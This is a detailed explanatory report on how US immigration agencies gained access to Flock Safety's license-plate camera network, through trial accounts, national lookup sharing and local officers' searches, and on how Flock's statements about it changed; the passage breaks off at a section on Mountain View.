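# How DHS and ICE gained access to Flock Safety's license-plate network

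## How Flock's network works and who can search it

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells license-plate readers, which are roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and create a searchable record of its plate, the time and the place. Its main customers are police departments and sheriff's offices, most of which let other agencies search their camera data. Between May 2025 and February 2026, journalists, university researchers and a US senator published evidence that parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had obtained data from these cameras, some of it for immigration enforcement. Yet Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, had no contract with Flock.

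Flock's customers own the data, and each decides whom to share it with. DHS and ICE gained access in several ways, none of which required a contract with ICE. Local officers ran searches at the request of ICE agents, and some shared their passwords with federal agents, who then ran their own searches. Flock gave trial accounts to three DHS bodies in 2025, and departments that had joined a nationwide pool had opened their cameras to everyone else in it. Cameras can also alert police when a car on a wanted list drives past, and such a list can include people ICE is looking for.

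Flock has repeatedly said that it has no contract with DHS, which is consistent with every access route described above. In November 2026, a spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that Flock was the only major plate-reader company without one, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*. ICE's interest in plate data predates the dispute over Flock. In 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch described ICE's use of a system run by Motorola, a competitor, as Stanley (2025) noted in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*.

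### From a passing car to a search result

When a car passes the Flock camera at Canyon Boulevard and Broadway in Boulder, Colorado, one of about thirty run by the city's police, the camera photographs it. Software turns the image into text giving the plate number and state, the car's make and color, and more than twenty other details, such as roof racks and bumper stickers, according to Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news outlet. Flock stores the text in a central database with the time and place. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) explains that the system also immediately compares the plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that police want to find. If there is a match, the system sends an alert.

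If there is no match, the record stays in the database. Weeks later, an officer may enter the plate number and a reason for the search, and the database returns a list of when and where Flock cameras recorded the car. An officer without a plate number can search some cameras by a description of the car.

The record contains no name, but police can usually find the owner's name and address in a vehicle registration database. The camera data then show where the car goes. Even without a registration record, a car's movements can identify a person. Will Freeman, a software engineer who founded the campaign group DeFlock, told Boulder Reporting Lab that in a test with one driver's plate data, it took a few minutes to work out where the driver lived and worked and when they usually came home.

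How far back a search can reach depends on the retention period each customer has chosen. Flock's default throughout 2025 was 30 days. In August 2026 the company cut it to seven, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. Existing customers keep their current period, according to chief executive Garrett Langley (2026) in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, so 30 days probably remains common. The limit covers only Flock's database. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights study of records from more than thirty local agencies in that state, notes that an agency that has run a search decides for itself how long to keep the results.

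The number of cameras has grown quickly. The Washington researchers reported more than 80,000 in October 2025. By August 2026 the company was advertising more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, or roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day, according to figures cited by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). In *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, Seets (2026) independently found a somewhat lower number, more than 100,000 Flock cameras, on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain and that may well miss some. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about 7,000 law-enforcement agencies use the system.

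Shopping malls, neighborhood associations, hardware chains and more than a hundred public school systems also have Flock cameras, and many of these customers pass their data to police automatically. One list of the networks open to the police in Yakima, Washington, included 92 Lowe's stores, some in other states. Flock does not let private customers search police data in return.

### Who can search whose cameras

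Flock uses "network" to mean the cameras and data of a single customer. Senator Ron Wyden (2025) of Oregon wrote in a letter to Langley that, by default, only the customer that paid for the cameras can search them. The customer's administrator can widen access. One-to-one sharing opens the network to one other named agency. Statewide lookup opens it to every enrolled agency in the state, and a related setting opens it to agencies within a chosen distance. National lookup opens it to every enrolled agency in the country, but Langley wrote in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it accepts only complete plate numbers. An officer cannot use it to search for all blue pickups with roof racks, for example.

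An administrator turns on national lookup by ticking one box. The police department in Renton, Washington, listed 91 agencies that had shared their cameras with it one-to-one, but its officers' searches ran across as many as 6,511 networks. The University of Washington researchers thought national lookup was the likely explanation for gaps of this kind, but the records they obtained did not show whether anyone had ticked the box.

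An agency may search Flock's national camera pool only if it adds its own cameras. Small departments gain a lot from this exchange, since one that shares a dozen cameras can search tens of thousands. In August 2025, Flock told Wyden's office that 75% of its law-enforcement customers had enrolled. Wyden attributed the high figure partly to Flock's assurances to customers that it gave DHS no access. Flock later conceded to his staff that these assurances had been wrong while the trial accounts were running, and blamed "internal miscommunication."

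Langley says each community decides whether to share its data. "It is a local decision," he wrote in June 2025. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Cities do choose their own sharing settings, but they may not be able to tell how other agencies use the data. Boulder's policy prohibited the use of its data for immigration enforcement, yet the city had national lookup switched on until June 2025. On January 1, 2025 alone, 5,438 searches included Boulder's cameras. The police department could not tell whether the agencies running those searches followed its policy. "We could not then, and cannot now, speak for any other agency," its spokesperson said. Boulder has since limited sharing to about 90 Colorado agencies, but it still can't tell whether they follow its policy.

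In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, a statement dated August 25, 2025, Flock Safety put federal users in a separate category and pledged to exclude them from statewide and national lookup, leaving them with one-to-one sharing. The change limits what federal accounts can search, but it does not stop a local officer from searching the national pool and passing the result to a federal agent.

### The reason field and the two audits

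An officer must fill in a reason field to run a search. Flock's training videos show little else that is required, apart from a case number in some departments, and the system does not require a warrant. By default, the reason field accepts any text. Wyden's staff examined 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month span, using records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had obtained through a public records request. In more than 14% of the searches, or about 1.6 million, the officer had typed only "investigation," with no case number. The Wisconsin Examiner found that officers at some agencies in that state had entered only a period as the reason.

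A department can make its own officers choose a search reason from a menu, but it cannot require this of outsiders who search its cameras. Langley said in June 2025 that every search requires a reason, but for part of that year this was not true. Wyden's staff learned of an optional setting that let a department's officers who gave a case number search other agencies' cameras without giving a reason. Flock removed the setting on August 18, shortly after the staff asked about it. A year later, the company announced a stricter rule that would require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, except in emergencies.

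Most of what the public knows about federal use of the network comes from these typed reasons, because Flock copies them into two logs. The Organization Audit lists searches by a customer's own users, on their own cameras or anyone else's. The Network Audit lists outside agencies' searches of that customer's cameras. The University of Washington researchers found the same fields in both logs: the user, the user's agency, the date, the period searched, the number of networks and cameras, the plate, the reason, the case number and any filters. However, Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide by independent researchers, describes the Organization Audit as more detailed.

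On May 23, 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, ran two searches for a vehicle over roughly the preceding day and gave the reason as "ICE." The sheriff's Organization Audit shows that the searches covered 89 networks but does not include their names. The searches also appear in the Network Audits of at least ten other Washington agencies, so the researchers could identify some of the 89 by collecting those agencies' logs.

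Neither log contains search results. The Yakima entries don't show whether any camera had seen the car, or what the user did with the answer. The Border Patrol ran more than a hundred searches that included Boulder's cameras before the city left the national pool, but the logs don't show whether those searches found anything there. The logs also have no field for the person on whose behalf an officer is searching, so a favor for ICE is visible only if the officer chose to type it. A Network Audit also doesn't make clear which setting gave an outsider access, because lookup searches and one-to-one searches end up in the same log, as van Pelt observed in *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*.

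Langley wrote that Flock permanently preserves every search in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. But when the University of Washington researchers asked for the files, five cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that reports their staff had never reviewed were not public records. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either report and had nothing to release. Flock rejected much of the study. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), the company complained of mischaracterizations and factual errors and said that the researchers had not asked it for information.

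### The federal agencies and the state laws

Several parts of DHS appear in the logs. ICE has two main divisions. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) handles deportations, so "ICE+ERO" in a reason field is among the clearest signs that a search was related to deportation. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates crimes, traditionally terrorism, child exploitation, and drug and human trafficking. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is a separate agency from ICE, and the Border Patrol is its uniformed force.

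Searches that mention HSI are hard to classify because the agency works on both criminal and immigration cases. Flock's own example of good cooperation is an HSI case in which police in Taylor, Michigan, used its cameras to investigate online child sex trafficking, which led to seven arrests. In 2025, however, the government moved much of HSI's staff to deportation work. The University of Washington researchers put the share at about 90%, and 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* put the number at more than ten thousand employees. When a police officer in Kent, Washington, typed "HSI assist" in July 2025, the search could have concerned a trafficker or a person with an expired visa. Including every mention of HSI in a count of immigration searches will therefore add some ordinary criminal cases, but leaving them all out will miss some immigration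 cases.

State law determines whether local officers may help ICE, and in many places they may. Since 2024, Illinois has required out-of-state agencies to attest that they will not use its plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. California bars its agencies from sharing plate data across state lines, and Flock switched off national lookup for them in March 2025. Washington had no law specific to plate readers as of October 2025, but a 2019 act forbids local police to give federal authorities nonpublic information for immigration enforcement, according to The Herald, a newspaper in Everett. Virginia limits plate readers to certain kinds of criminal investigation, and a law that took effect there in July 2025 restricts sharing. The University of Washington researchers concluded from earlier work that agencies regularly violate the Illinois, California and Virginia laws, and Flock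 has acknowledged to California agencies that some communities there shared data out of state.

### The disclosures in order

The public learned bit by bit how DHS and ICE gained access to the network, and Flock's account of its dealings with federal agencies changed over that time. Most of the dates below come from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a running log of news and documents on the subject.

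- May 27, 2025: 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reveals searches that local police ran for ICE, using logs from Danville, Illinois.
- July 16, 2025: VPM News reports that an analyst at the federal firearms bureau used Richmond, Virginia's system in an immigration case.
- August 6, 2025: Two members of Congress, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), write to Langley with concerns about mass surveillance.
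- August 2025: The Denver station 9News reports that the Border Patrol has a Flock account of its own.
- August 25, 2025: Flock acknowledges trial accounts for CBP and HSI and says that it has paused them.
- October 9, 2025: The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism counts nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches of Virginia cameras in twelve months.
- October 16, 2025: Wyden discloses that the Secret Service, which is also part of DHS, and the Navy's criminal investigators had trial access too.
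- October 21, 2025: The University of Washington researchers report Border Patrol searches of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized them.
- February 10, 2026: The 74, an education news site, reports that police searches for immigration enforcement reached school districts' cameras.

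## Trial accounts that Flock gave to HSI and CBP

Two parts of DHS that work on immigration had their own Flock logins in 2025. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the criminal-investigation arm of ICE, had one for two months in the spring, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had one from May until late August. These accounts let federal agents search for a plate themselves instead of asking a police officer to do it. Flock has not named ICE's deportation arm, ERO, as an account holder.

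Flock calls these trials "pilots." It used to let prospective customers test the product before signing a contract, and it made the same offer to federal agencies. The company says neither HSI nor CBP later signed one.

### Which agencies had accounts, and when

Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), a page on the company's website, gives the start and end dates of each trial. HSI's ran from March 3 to May 1, 2025, and CBP's from May 9 to August 24, leaving only seven days between them when neither agency had a trial account. The page also lists five trials outside DHS, for the FBI, the National Park Service in Tennessee, NCIS, and the ATF's Louisville and Nashville offices. Some of these lasted much longer, and the park service kept its account for more than three years.

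Flock calls the list a full timeline, but it leaves out the Secret Service, which is also part of DHS. Flock officials had told Senator Wyden's staff in September 2025 that the Secret Service also had access, so either the timeline is incomplete or the officials were mistaken. The Secret Service told 404 Media that it does not comment on the systems it uses, and ICE did not respond. NCIS confirmed that it had evaluated Flock's software and said it no longer had access.

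Police records support Flock's dates for CBP. In logs from Washington state, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found searches by "US Border Patrol [Federal]" from May 9 through August 24, the first and last days in Flock's timeline. Flock's software produces these logs, so they are not a fully independent check. But local police released them to the researchers, who published their findings at least three months before Flock posted its dates online.

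Less evidence confirms the HSI trial. A sharing report from the Yakima police, dated May 19, 2025, lists "Homeland Security Investigations [Federal] [Inactive]," which fits an account that had closed on May 1. But the same report gives 6:03 p.m. on May 19 as the time Yakima began sharing with both HSI and the Border Patrol, more than two weeks after HSI's trial had supposedly ended. A bulk change to the department's settings could explain this, but the records don't confirm it. A less detailed report from the same day lists neither agency.

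Flock told Wyden's staff that HSI ran about 175 searches during its trial, roughly three a day, and that CBP ran about 200, roughly two a day. The CBP figure is hard to reconcile with the thousands of Border Patrol searches that the Washington researchers found in local logs.

Langley said the trials were meant to help the two agencies fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. The Washington logs only partly support this. They show dozens of Border Patrol users, some of whom gave reasons such as "narcotics trafficking" or "money laundering," while others entered "immigration," "targeting" or just "USBP," the Border Patrol's initials. Some entered "USBP/HSI," which suggests that Border Patrol agents were running searches connected with HSI's work after HSI's own account had closed.

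Wyden's letter gives no reasons for HSI's searches. Some may have been for deportation work, since so much of HSI's staff moved to it in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### How the CBP account became public

The CBP account came to light when the Denver station 9News obtained documents through a public records request. They showed that police in Loveland, a city in northern Colorado, were sharing their plate data with the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's summary of the story, *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol*, Flock said that the Border Patrol was not a customer and was not in the nationwide network. The company described the arrangement as "a 1-to-1 sharing relationship" with Loveland and said that ICE, the Border Patrol and CBP had no direct access. It was still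 looking into how the sharing had begun.

This explanation left out how the Border Patrol could receive Loveland's data. One-to-one sharing connects two organizations inside Flock's system, so the Border Patrol must have had some kind of account. By August 21, 2025, 9News had reported that it had one. Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) noted in an update to its story that federal agents could use the account to request access from local police departments.

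The news contradicted what Flock had been telling its customers. *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025), the activist site Ban the Cams' summary of the second 9News report, describes how Flock assured a local police chief that federal agencies had no access, and how the chief then learned of the arrangement with CBP.

Flock still presented the access as narrow. Police departments had to accept an invitation from the Border Patrol, and Loveland had done so. But a few days later, 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* drew on records from three police departments and found that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One of the departments said it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP.

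Flock was advertising more than 80,000 cameras around that time, so CBP's searches covered roughly the whole network. A single query for one plate can reach all of those cameras, so the figure doesn't mean agents were watching 80,000 cameras.

Flock's spokesperson told 9News that agencies across the country had accepted the Border Patrol's invitations, but repeated that the Border Patrol was not on the nationwide network, according to an extract from the article on beSpacific, a legal research blog. Both statements could be true only if thousands of customers had individually agreed to share with the Border Patrol in about three and a half months. That is very unlikely, and Boulder's police department is a clear counterexample. It has no agreement with the Border Patrol, according to the City of Boulder's *Flock Safety* page, yet more than a hundred Border Patrol searches included its cameras.

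National lookup is the more likely explanation. Wyden wrote that CBP had been able to use it. In its October 2025 reply to the University of Washington study, Flock said that it had made a change months earlier "to remove federal agencies from National and State Lookup altogether," which implies that federal agencies had been in those pools.

### The Illinois audit

Officials in Illinois came across the CBP trial in the same month. In June 2025, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had announced an audit of Flock's data sharing after out-of-state police used the system to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. His staff examined a sample of 12 local law-enforcement agencies. The results, announced on August 25, appear in a press release that the Citizen Newspaper Group, a Chicago-area publisher, reprinted as *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of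 State Law*.

The audit found that Flock lacked proper safeguards for sharing data and that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras through a pilot program. According to the release, Flock's leadership "was unaware of" the program. Giannoulias ordered the company to cut off CBP's access and called the sharing "a clear violation of the state law." The release did not say how many searches CBP ran in Illinois, why it ran them or which of the 12 agencies they reached.

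*Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025), published by Capitol News Illinois, reported that Flock admitted its compliance controls had been too weak but rejected the conclusion that it had broken state law. The dispute may depend on the trial's purpose. Illinois bans sharing for immigration or abortion enforcement, so Flock could argue that the ban didn't cover a trial meant for trafficking and fentanyl cases. Giannoulias treated CBP's access as a violation in itself, which is understandable because CBP's main work includes immigration enforcement. The Washington logs that list "immigration" as a reason also weaken Flock's position, although they don't show that the same thing happened in Illinois.

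A court may never need to decide, because the law sets no specific penalty for breaking it. Giannoulias's office said it was still investigating and had been in talks with the state attorney general. Flock said it was unaware of any investigation. The city of Evanston, near Chicago, switched off its Flock cameras and began to cancel its contract without waiting for the outcome.

### What Flock said about DHS, and when it was true

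Flock's account changed several times between the summer of 2025 and the following January.

| Date | Flock's statement | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 25, 2025 | Flock has no relationship with DHS (told to customers) | False whenever HSI or CBP had a trial account |
| August 2025, first reply to 9News | ICE, the Border Patrol and CBP have no direct access | False, because CBP had an account until August 24 |
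| August 2025, second reply to 9News | The Border Patrol has an account but is not on the nationwide network | True about the account; police logs contradict the rest |
| August 25, 2025 | Flock has no current DHS contract but has run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI | Apparently true, but with no mention of the Secret Service |
| September 2025 | CBP, HSI, the Secret Service and NCIS had access; Flock had "inaccurately informed" customers (told to Wyden's staff) | True about the false assurances; the CBP search count is doubtful |
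| October 2025 | Flock never shares customers' data without their knowledge or permission | At least one police department said it had not known about CBP |
| January 2026 | ICE has no direct access | Probably true by then, eight months after HSI's trial ended |

Flock has admitted that its assurances to customers were wrong, but it is harder to say whether anyone at the company lied. Wyden wrote that Flock "deceived" its police customers. Flock attributes the false assurances to a miscommunication inside the company. The Illinois release supports that explanation, since executives who did not know about the CBP trial could have denied it in good faith. Langley's August 25 statement, in which Flock said it had gone through its audit logs to find out what had happened, also supports it.

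Still, someone at Flock set up the accounts, and the company had been running federal trials since 2021. Langley also had good reason to ask about the accounts by June 19, six weeks into CBP's trial, when he published Flock Safety's statement on federal cooperation in response to reports that local police were running searches for ICE. The public did not learn of the CBP account for another two months. The available evidence is consistent with Flock reassuring people without checking first, but it does not rule out that some employees knew the assurances were false.

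Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied to Wyden that October. Haley argued that credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible among the 6,000 communities using the devices, according to Hansen-White (2025), a reporter at the Oregon public radio station KLCC. He also complained that critics were using the company's openness against it. Even if police abuse is rare, that doesn't show whether Flock told its customers the truth about DHS.

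Flock wrote in the January 2026 version of *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* that "ICE does not have direct access to Flock cameras, systems, or data." The page did not mention the trials. The statement was in the present tense, so it was accurate if HSI's account closed in May 2025. But many readers would have taken it to mean that ICE had never had access, which was false. The ACLU of Maine called the page "disingenuous."

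By March 2026, Flock had added its timeline of federal trials to the page and qualified the opening claim to say that ICE has no direct access "unless the agencies that control their data expressly and deliberately allow it." Flock still answers the question in the page's title with "No" and still says that it does not work with ICE. Further down, the page lists the HSI trial without explaining that HSI is part of ICE. It also says that Flock announced in August 2025 that it would stop running federal trials, but Langley said that month only that the company had "paused" them.

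Paige Todd, a co-founder of Flock, made a broader denial in *Critical public safety technology*, a 2026 guest column in the Denver Gazette. Todd wrote that the claim that Flock had shared data with federal immigration authorities "has never been true." A few paragraphs later, Todd acknowledged the HSI and CBP trials and said the company had failed to communicate clearly about them. Todd seems to reason that the police departments did the sharing, because federal users could search only the cameras of agencies that had opted in.

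That description is fair for Loveland, which accepted an invitation from the Border Patrol. It is much less convincing for a department that joined a national pool while Flock was telling customers that DHS had no access, because that department chose to share its data widely based on false information about who could search it. Todd also wrote that agencies that are not Flock customers have no direct access to the platform. But according to the column, HSI and CBP did have direct access, because the trials let them test the system "before becoming customers."

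Todd credited Flock's permanent audit logs with exposing the trials and concluded that "the system's accountability worked as designed." Without the logs, the Washington researchers could not have traced the Border Patrol's searches, and 404 Media could not have established how many cameras those searches covered. But in the cases that became public, reporters, researchers and state auditors did most of the checking. In Washington, some local records officers did not seem to know how to open the audits. CBP's trial ran for more than three months before the public heard of it.

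### Whether DHS has a contract with Flock

Flock has consistently denied having a DHS contract, and this denial has held up better than its statements about access. The main claim to the contrary comes from a student policy brief that the University of Michigan published in June 2026. In *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, Gibbons-Shapiro (2026) wrote that ICE had "recently contracted with Flock Safety" to get real-time plate data.

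The brief does not specify when ICE signed the contract, how much it paid or what it bought. The notes to that passage cite articles by 404 Media and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, not a contract or a purchase record. In May 2025, 404 Media first revealed that local police were running searches for ICE, and correctly reported that ICE had no formal contract for the tool. But HSI's trial had ended less than four weeks earlier, and CBP's was under way.

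The brief's claim is probably a mistake, since later reports also contradict it. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* reported that Flock does not allow ICE to obtain contracts for its cameras and databases. Flock's November denial to *The Atlantic*, which Wilkins relayed, also came after the brief.

Some of the confusion may arise because Flock does have federal customers, including national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases. They can arrange one-to-one data sharing with police departments that agree to it. In Illinois, Adams found that the US Postal Inspection Service and an Air Force base were among the outside agencies with access to local plate data. None of these belongs to DHS, so Flock can truthfully say that it has federal customers but no DHS contract.

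Most of the evidence against a DHS contract with Flock comes from the company itself, whose earlier assurances about DHS were wrong. Federal spending records would be better evidence because agencies have to report most of their contracts publicly. The Michigan brief cites no such record. But even a complete search would probably have missed the 2025 trials, because HSI and CBP used Flock without a contract.

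## Shared lookups that opened cities' cameras to outside agencies

Federal trial accounts came with no cameras, so when CBP's trial began in May 2025, its users could search only the cameras that Flock's customers had opened to them. Some police departments had agreed to share with the Border Patrol one-to-one. Many others had joined the national lookup pool, which let the Border Patrol search their cameras without contacting them.

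### How one account reached thousands of departments

One-to-one sharing starts with a request, such as the Border Patrol's invitation to Loveland, which someone at the receiving department normally has to accept. A department can also choose to accept requests automatically, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), which obtained Flock's training materials through public records requests. With that option on, a department could start sharing with the Border Patrol before any of its staff had read the request.

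National lookup needs no request, and the department's part in it ends early:

1. An administrator ticks "Enable National Lookup," usually so that the department's own officers can search cameras elsewhere.
2. The department's cameras join the pool, open to every other enrolled agency.
3. Flock gives a federal agency an account and lets it use the same tool.
4. A federal agent enters a full plate number and a reason, and the search runs across the whole pool.
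5. The search adds a line to each department's Network Audit, which someone there will see only by opening the log.

A department that turned on national lookup in 2023 had agreed to share with every agency in the pool, including any that joined later. When Flock added CBP two years later, that setting also covered the Border Patrol, and the department did not have to agree again. Mukilteo, a small city north of Seattle, had national lookup on during CBP's trial. Its police chief, Andy Illyn, said that a message from Flock in August 2025 had read like a notice of system updates. The Daily Herald's *Records* (2025) reported that, according to Illyn, Flock had never told the department about the trial, or that "if nationwide search is on, they have access to your cameras."

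A lookup search checks a plate against every network in the pool, not just a chosen city's. Ryan Rutledge, the deputy police chief in Renton, Washington, said the Border Patrol had run "blanket searches" covering thousands of agencies, according to *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*, a Seattle Times story reprinted by Government Technology. Mill Creek, another city near Seattle, opened a Flock account in 2024 but had no working cameras until September 29, 2025. Its log still lists federal searches from the first half of 2025, when it had no data to return, apparently because its network was in the pool with all the others.

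### Border Patrol searches in the Washington logs

The most detailed evidence on both kinds of sharing comes from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. In July 2025 its researchers began asking 48 Washington State law-enforcement agencies known to use Flock for their Organization Audits, Network Audits and Network Sharing reports, which list each agency's one-to-one partners. Thirty-five had supplied some records when the study came out that October, but the researchers had complete data for only 21.

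They then compared the logs with the lists. When an agency's log showed Border Patrol searches, one-to-one sharing could explain them if the agency's sharing list named the Border Patrol. If it did not, the Border Patrol must have gained access another way.

At least eight agencies shared directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025: the Benton County sheriff and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. At least ten police departments had Border Patrol searches in their logs without having explicitly authorized them: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton.

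That makes 18 agencies, but the researchers found Border Patrol searches at 17. Arlington and Sunnyside shared directly with the Border Patrol but had not released their logs. The Yakima County sheriff's log shows Border Patrol searches, but the county had not yet released its sharing list, so the researchers could not tell how the Border Patrol gained access.

Of the 21 agencies with complete data, 16 had Border Patrol searches in their logs. The 21 are the agencies that answered rather than a random sample, so the statewide proportion could be higher or lower. Their logs also cover different months. Prosser's ends in May 2025 and covers only the first weeks of CBP's trial, but it already includes Border Patrol searches.

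A sharing list shows only which agencies a department was sharing with at the time, so the distinction between direct and unauthorized access is less certain than it appears. Arlington's list named the Border Patrol in July but not in September. One of the ten departments could have shared with the Border Patrol in May, removed it in June and given the researchers a list without it in July, though it is unlikely that all ten did.

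Police officials in Auburn and Lakewood, which account for two of the eight direct shares, told the Seattle Times that they had not given the Border Patrol permission, even though their sharing lists named it. An employee may have accepted a request without telling the chief, or the automatic setting may have accepted it. Yakima's log contains Border Patrol searches from before May 19, the start date on its sharing list, so the Border Patrol apparently had access before the department shared with it one-to-one.

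The Border Patrol does not appear in the logs of the Douglas and Kittitas county sheriffs or the police in Lynnwood, Mount Vernon and Olympia. The University of Washington researchers noted that the Kittitas, Mount Vernon and Olympia logs had no immigration-related searches by other police either, and attributed this to the three agencies sharing only within Washington. Their appendix supports that for Mount Vernon and Olympia, but Kittitas County's sharing list included organizations outside the state. The Kittitas sheriff had also released only one month of the log.

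### Whether the ten departments had switched on national lookup

The study could not establish how the Border Patrol gained access to the ten departments' cameras. Flock may have granted it access regardless of the departments' settings, or the departments may have turned on national lookup themselves. Phil Neff, the study's research coordinator, called the second possibility "the most likely explanation we've heard" in The Spokesman-Review's *Border Patrol, ICE tapped into Washington police surveillance systems*.

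Renton's records show that the city's sharing list included no federal agency and no organization outside Washington. But on June 23, 2025, the Border Patrol ran two searches that included Renton's cameras, giving "usbp" as the reason.

Renton's own officers searched as many as 6,511 networks at a time, though only 91 had shared their cameras with the city one-to-one, which indicates that the officers used national lookup. An agency must add its own cameras to the national pool before it can search there, so Renton's cameras were almost certainly in the pool, where the Border Patrol could search them too.

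Police in Everett, a larger city to the north, turned national lookup off on July 11, 2025. Their searches had covered up to 6,372 networks earlier that month, but covered no more than 252 from that day on. Renton's gap is about the same size, which suggests that national lookup explains it. Renton's police all but confirmed this in October, when they switched off national lookup and said they had made the city's data available through it "unintentionally."

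Later reports help explain the access at two more of the ten departments. The Daily Herald found that Mukilteo had national lookup turned on, and that out-of-state searches stopped appearing in its log after police turned the feature off in October. East Wenatchee police disabled a default setting after learning that the Border Patrol had used their data, according to the local broadcaster NCWLIFE, which did not name the setting. National lookup remains the likely explanation for the other seven departments, but it lacks similar confirmation.

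Flock itself gave that explanation to at least one customer outside Washington. Police in Syracuse, New York, said the company had told them that CBP's searches included their cameras. The department had no sharing arrangement with federal agencies, but those agencies "were able to access SPD data through the National Lookup Search tool," a police official said in a statement that the University of Washington researchers quoted. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a city oversight body in California, also attributed CBP's access to Illinois cameras to national lookup, although it was summarizing the Illinois audit secondhand.

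HSI probably used the pool as well. The Daily Herald counted at least 175 searches by the Department of Homeland Security between March and May 2025 in the logs of a few small cities in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. The dates fit HSI's trial, and the count fits the total that Flock gave Wyden's staff. If these are the same searches, nearly every plate that HSI looked up was also checked against these cities' cameras. The match may be partly a coincidence, because one search can appear in several cities' logs and the newspaper may have counted some more than once.

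Lynnwood's cameras went live on June 29, 2025, and the police had national lookup on for about 11 days in all. In that time, agencies outside Washington ran more than 100,000 searches that included Lynnwood's network. None of the searches in its log came from a federal agency, although the Border Patrol searched other Washington networks more often in July than in May. This could be chance, or the Border Patrol's access may have depended on something besides the national lookup setting.

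### Flock's answer to the study

Flock Safety published its rebuttal the day after the study came out. The company wrote that customers have "complete control over their sharing relationships," that it never shares their data without their knowledge or permission, and that it never enrolls them in automatic sharing. It did not dispute that the Border Patrol had searched the ten departments' cameras.

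The records support Flock fairly well on the question of permission. When Everett turned the switch off, its officers' searches lost more than 6,000 networks. Mukilteo's log shows that the switch also worked on outside agencies' searches of its cameras. In Renton and Mukilteo, at least, the Border Patrol seems to have gained access through a setting that the police could have turned off, though the researchers called its unauthorized access a "back door," which suggests a secret way around the settings.

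Flock's claim that agencies knowingly shared data is much weaker, because a police chief can know that the city is in a national pool without knowing that the Border Patrol is in it too. Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told The Daily Herald that it was inaccurate to say agencies had shared data without knowing it, since Flock never enrolls them automatically. But police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they learned of the searches from the researchers. In Mukilteo, Illyn found out when the study was published, after federal agencies had searched the city's data more than 1,000 times.

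The departments could have found the searches in their own logs if they had known what to look for. One log obtained by the ACLU of Massachusetts contained more than 450,000 searches from 30 days in the spring of 2025. A few Border Patrol entries would be easy to miss in a file that size, even for a department that opened it every month.

When Lakewood's police asked Flock about the study, the company said the Border Patrol had not searched the department's data for immigration enforcement, according to Government Technology. It is hard to see how Flock could have been sure, given the reasons some Border Patrol users in Washington had entered for their searches.

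It is also unclear who ticked the boxes. Wyden wrote in his letter that a new customer's cameras are closed to everyone else by default. But Lynnwood's police found lookup turned on within days of their cameras' launch, and Mill Creek turned it off two days after its cameras went live. Lynnwood's chief, Cole Langdon, said that when the department asked why out-of-state agencies were getting in, Flock replied, "you've got to disable this setting." Wyden could still be right about the default, since someone may have ticked the box while setting up the account, but the Washington records don't show whether that person worked for the police or for Flock.

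Flock's standard contract also casts doubt on its claim that customers have complete control. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the contract lets the company disclose an agency's data and "provide Footage search access to law enforcement for investigative purposes only." The group reads this as allowing Flock to share data with other police and federal agencies even when a department has restricted access in its settings. Boston's police appear to have removed that right from their contract before they tested the cameras. There is no sign that Flock used the clause to give DHS access, and national lookup made doing so unnecessary.

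### Mountain View

The argument over who had given outside agencies access to the cameras intensified in California in early 2026. The state has banned sharing plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies since 2016, so no department there should have had national lookup turned on.

To prevent this kind of sharing, Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, required its police chief or a deputy to approve every agency that could search its cameras, and it prohibited sharing outside California. On January 30, 2026, the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) disclosed that both rules had failed.

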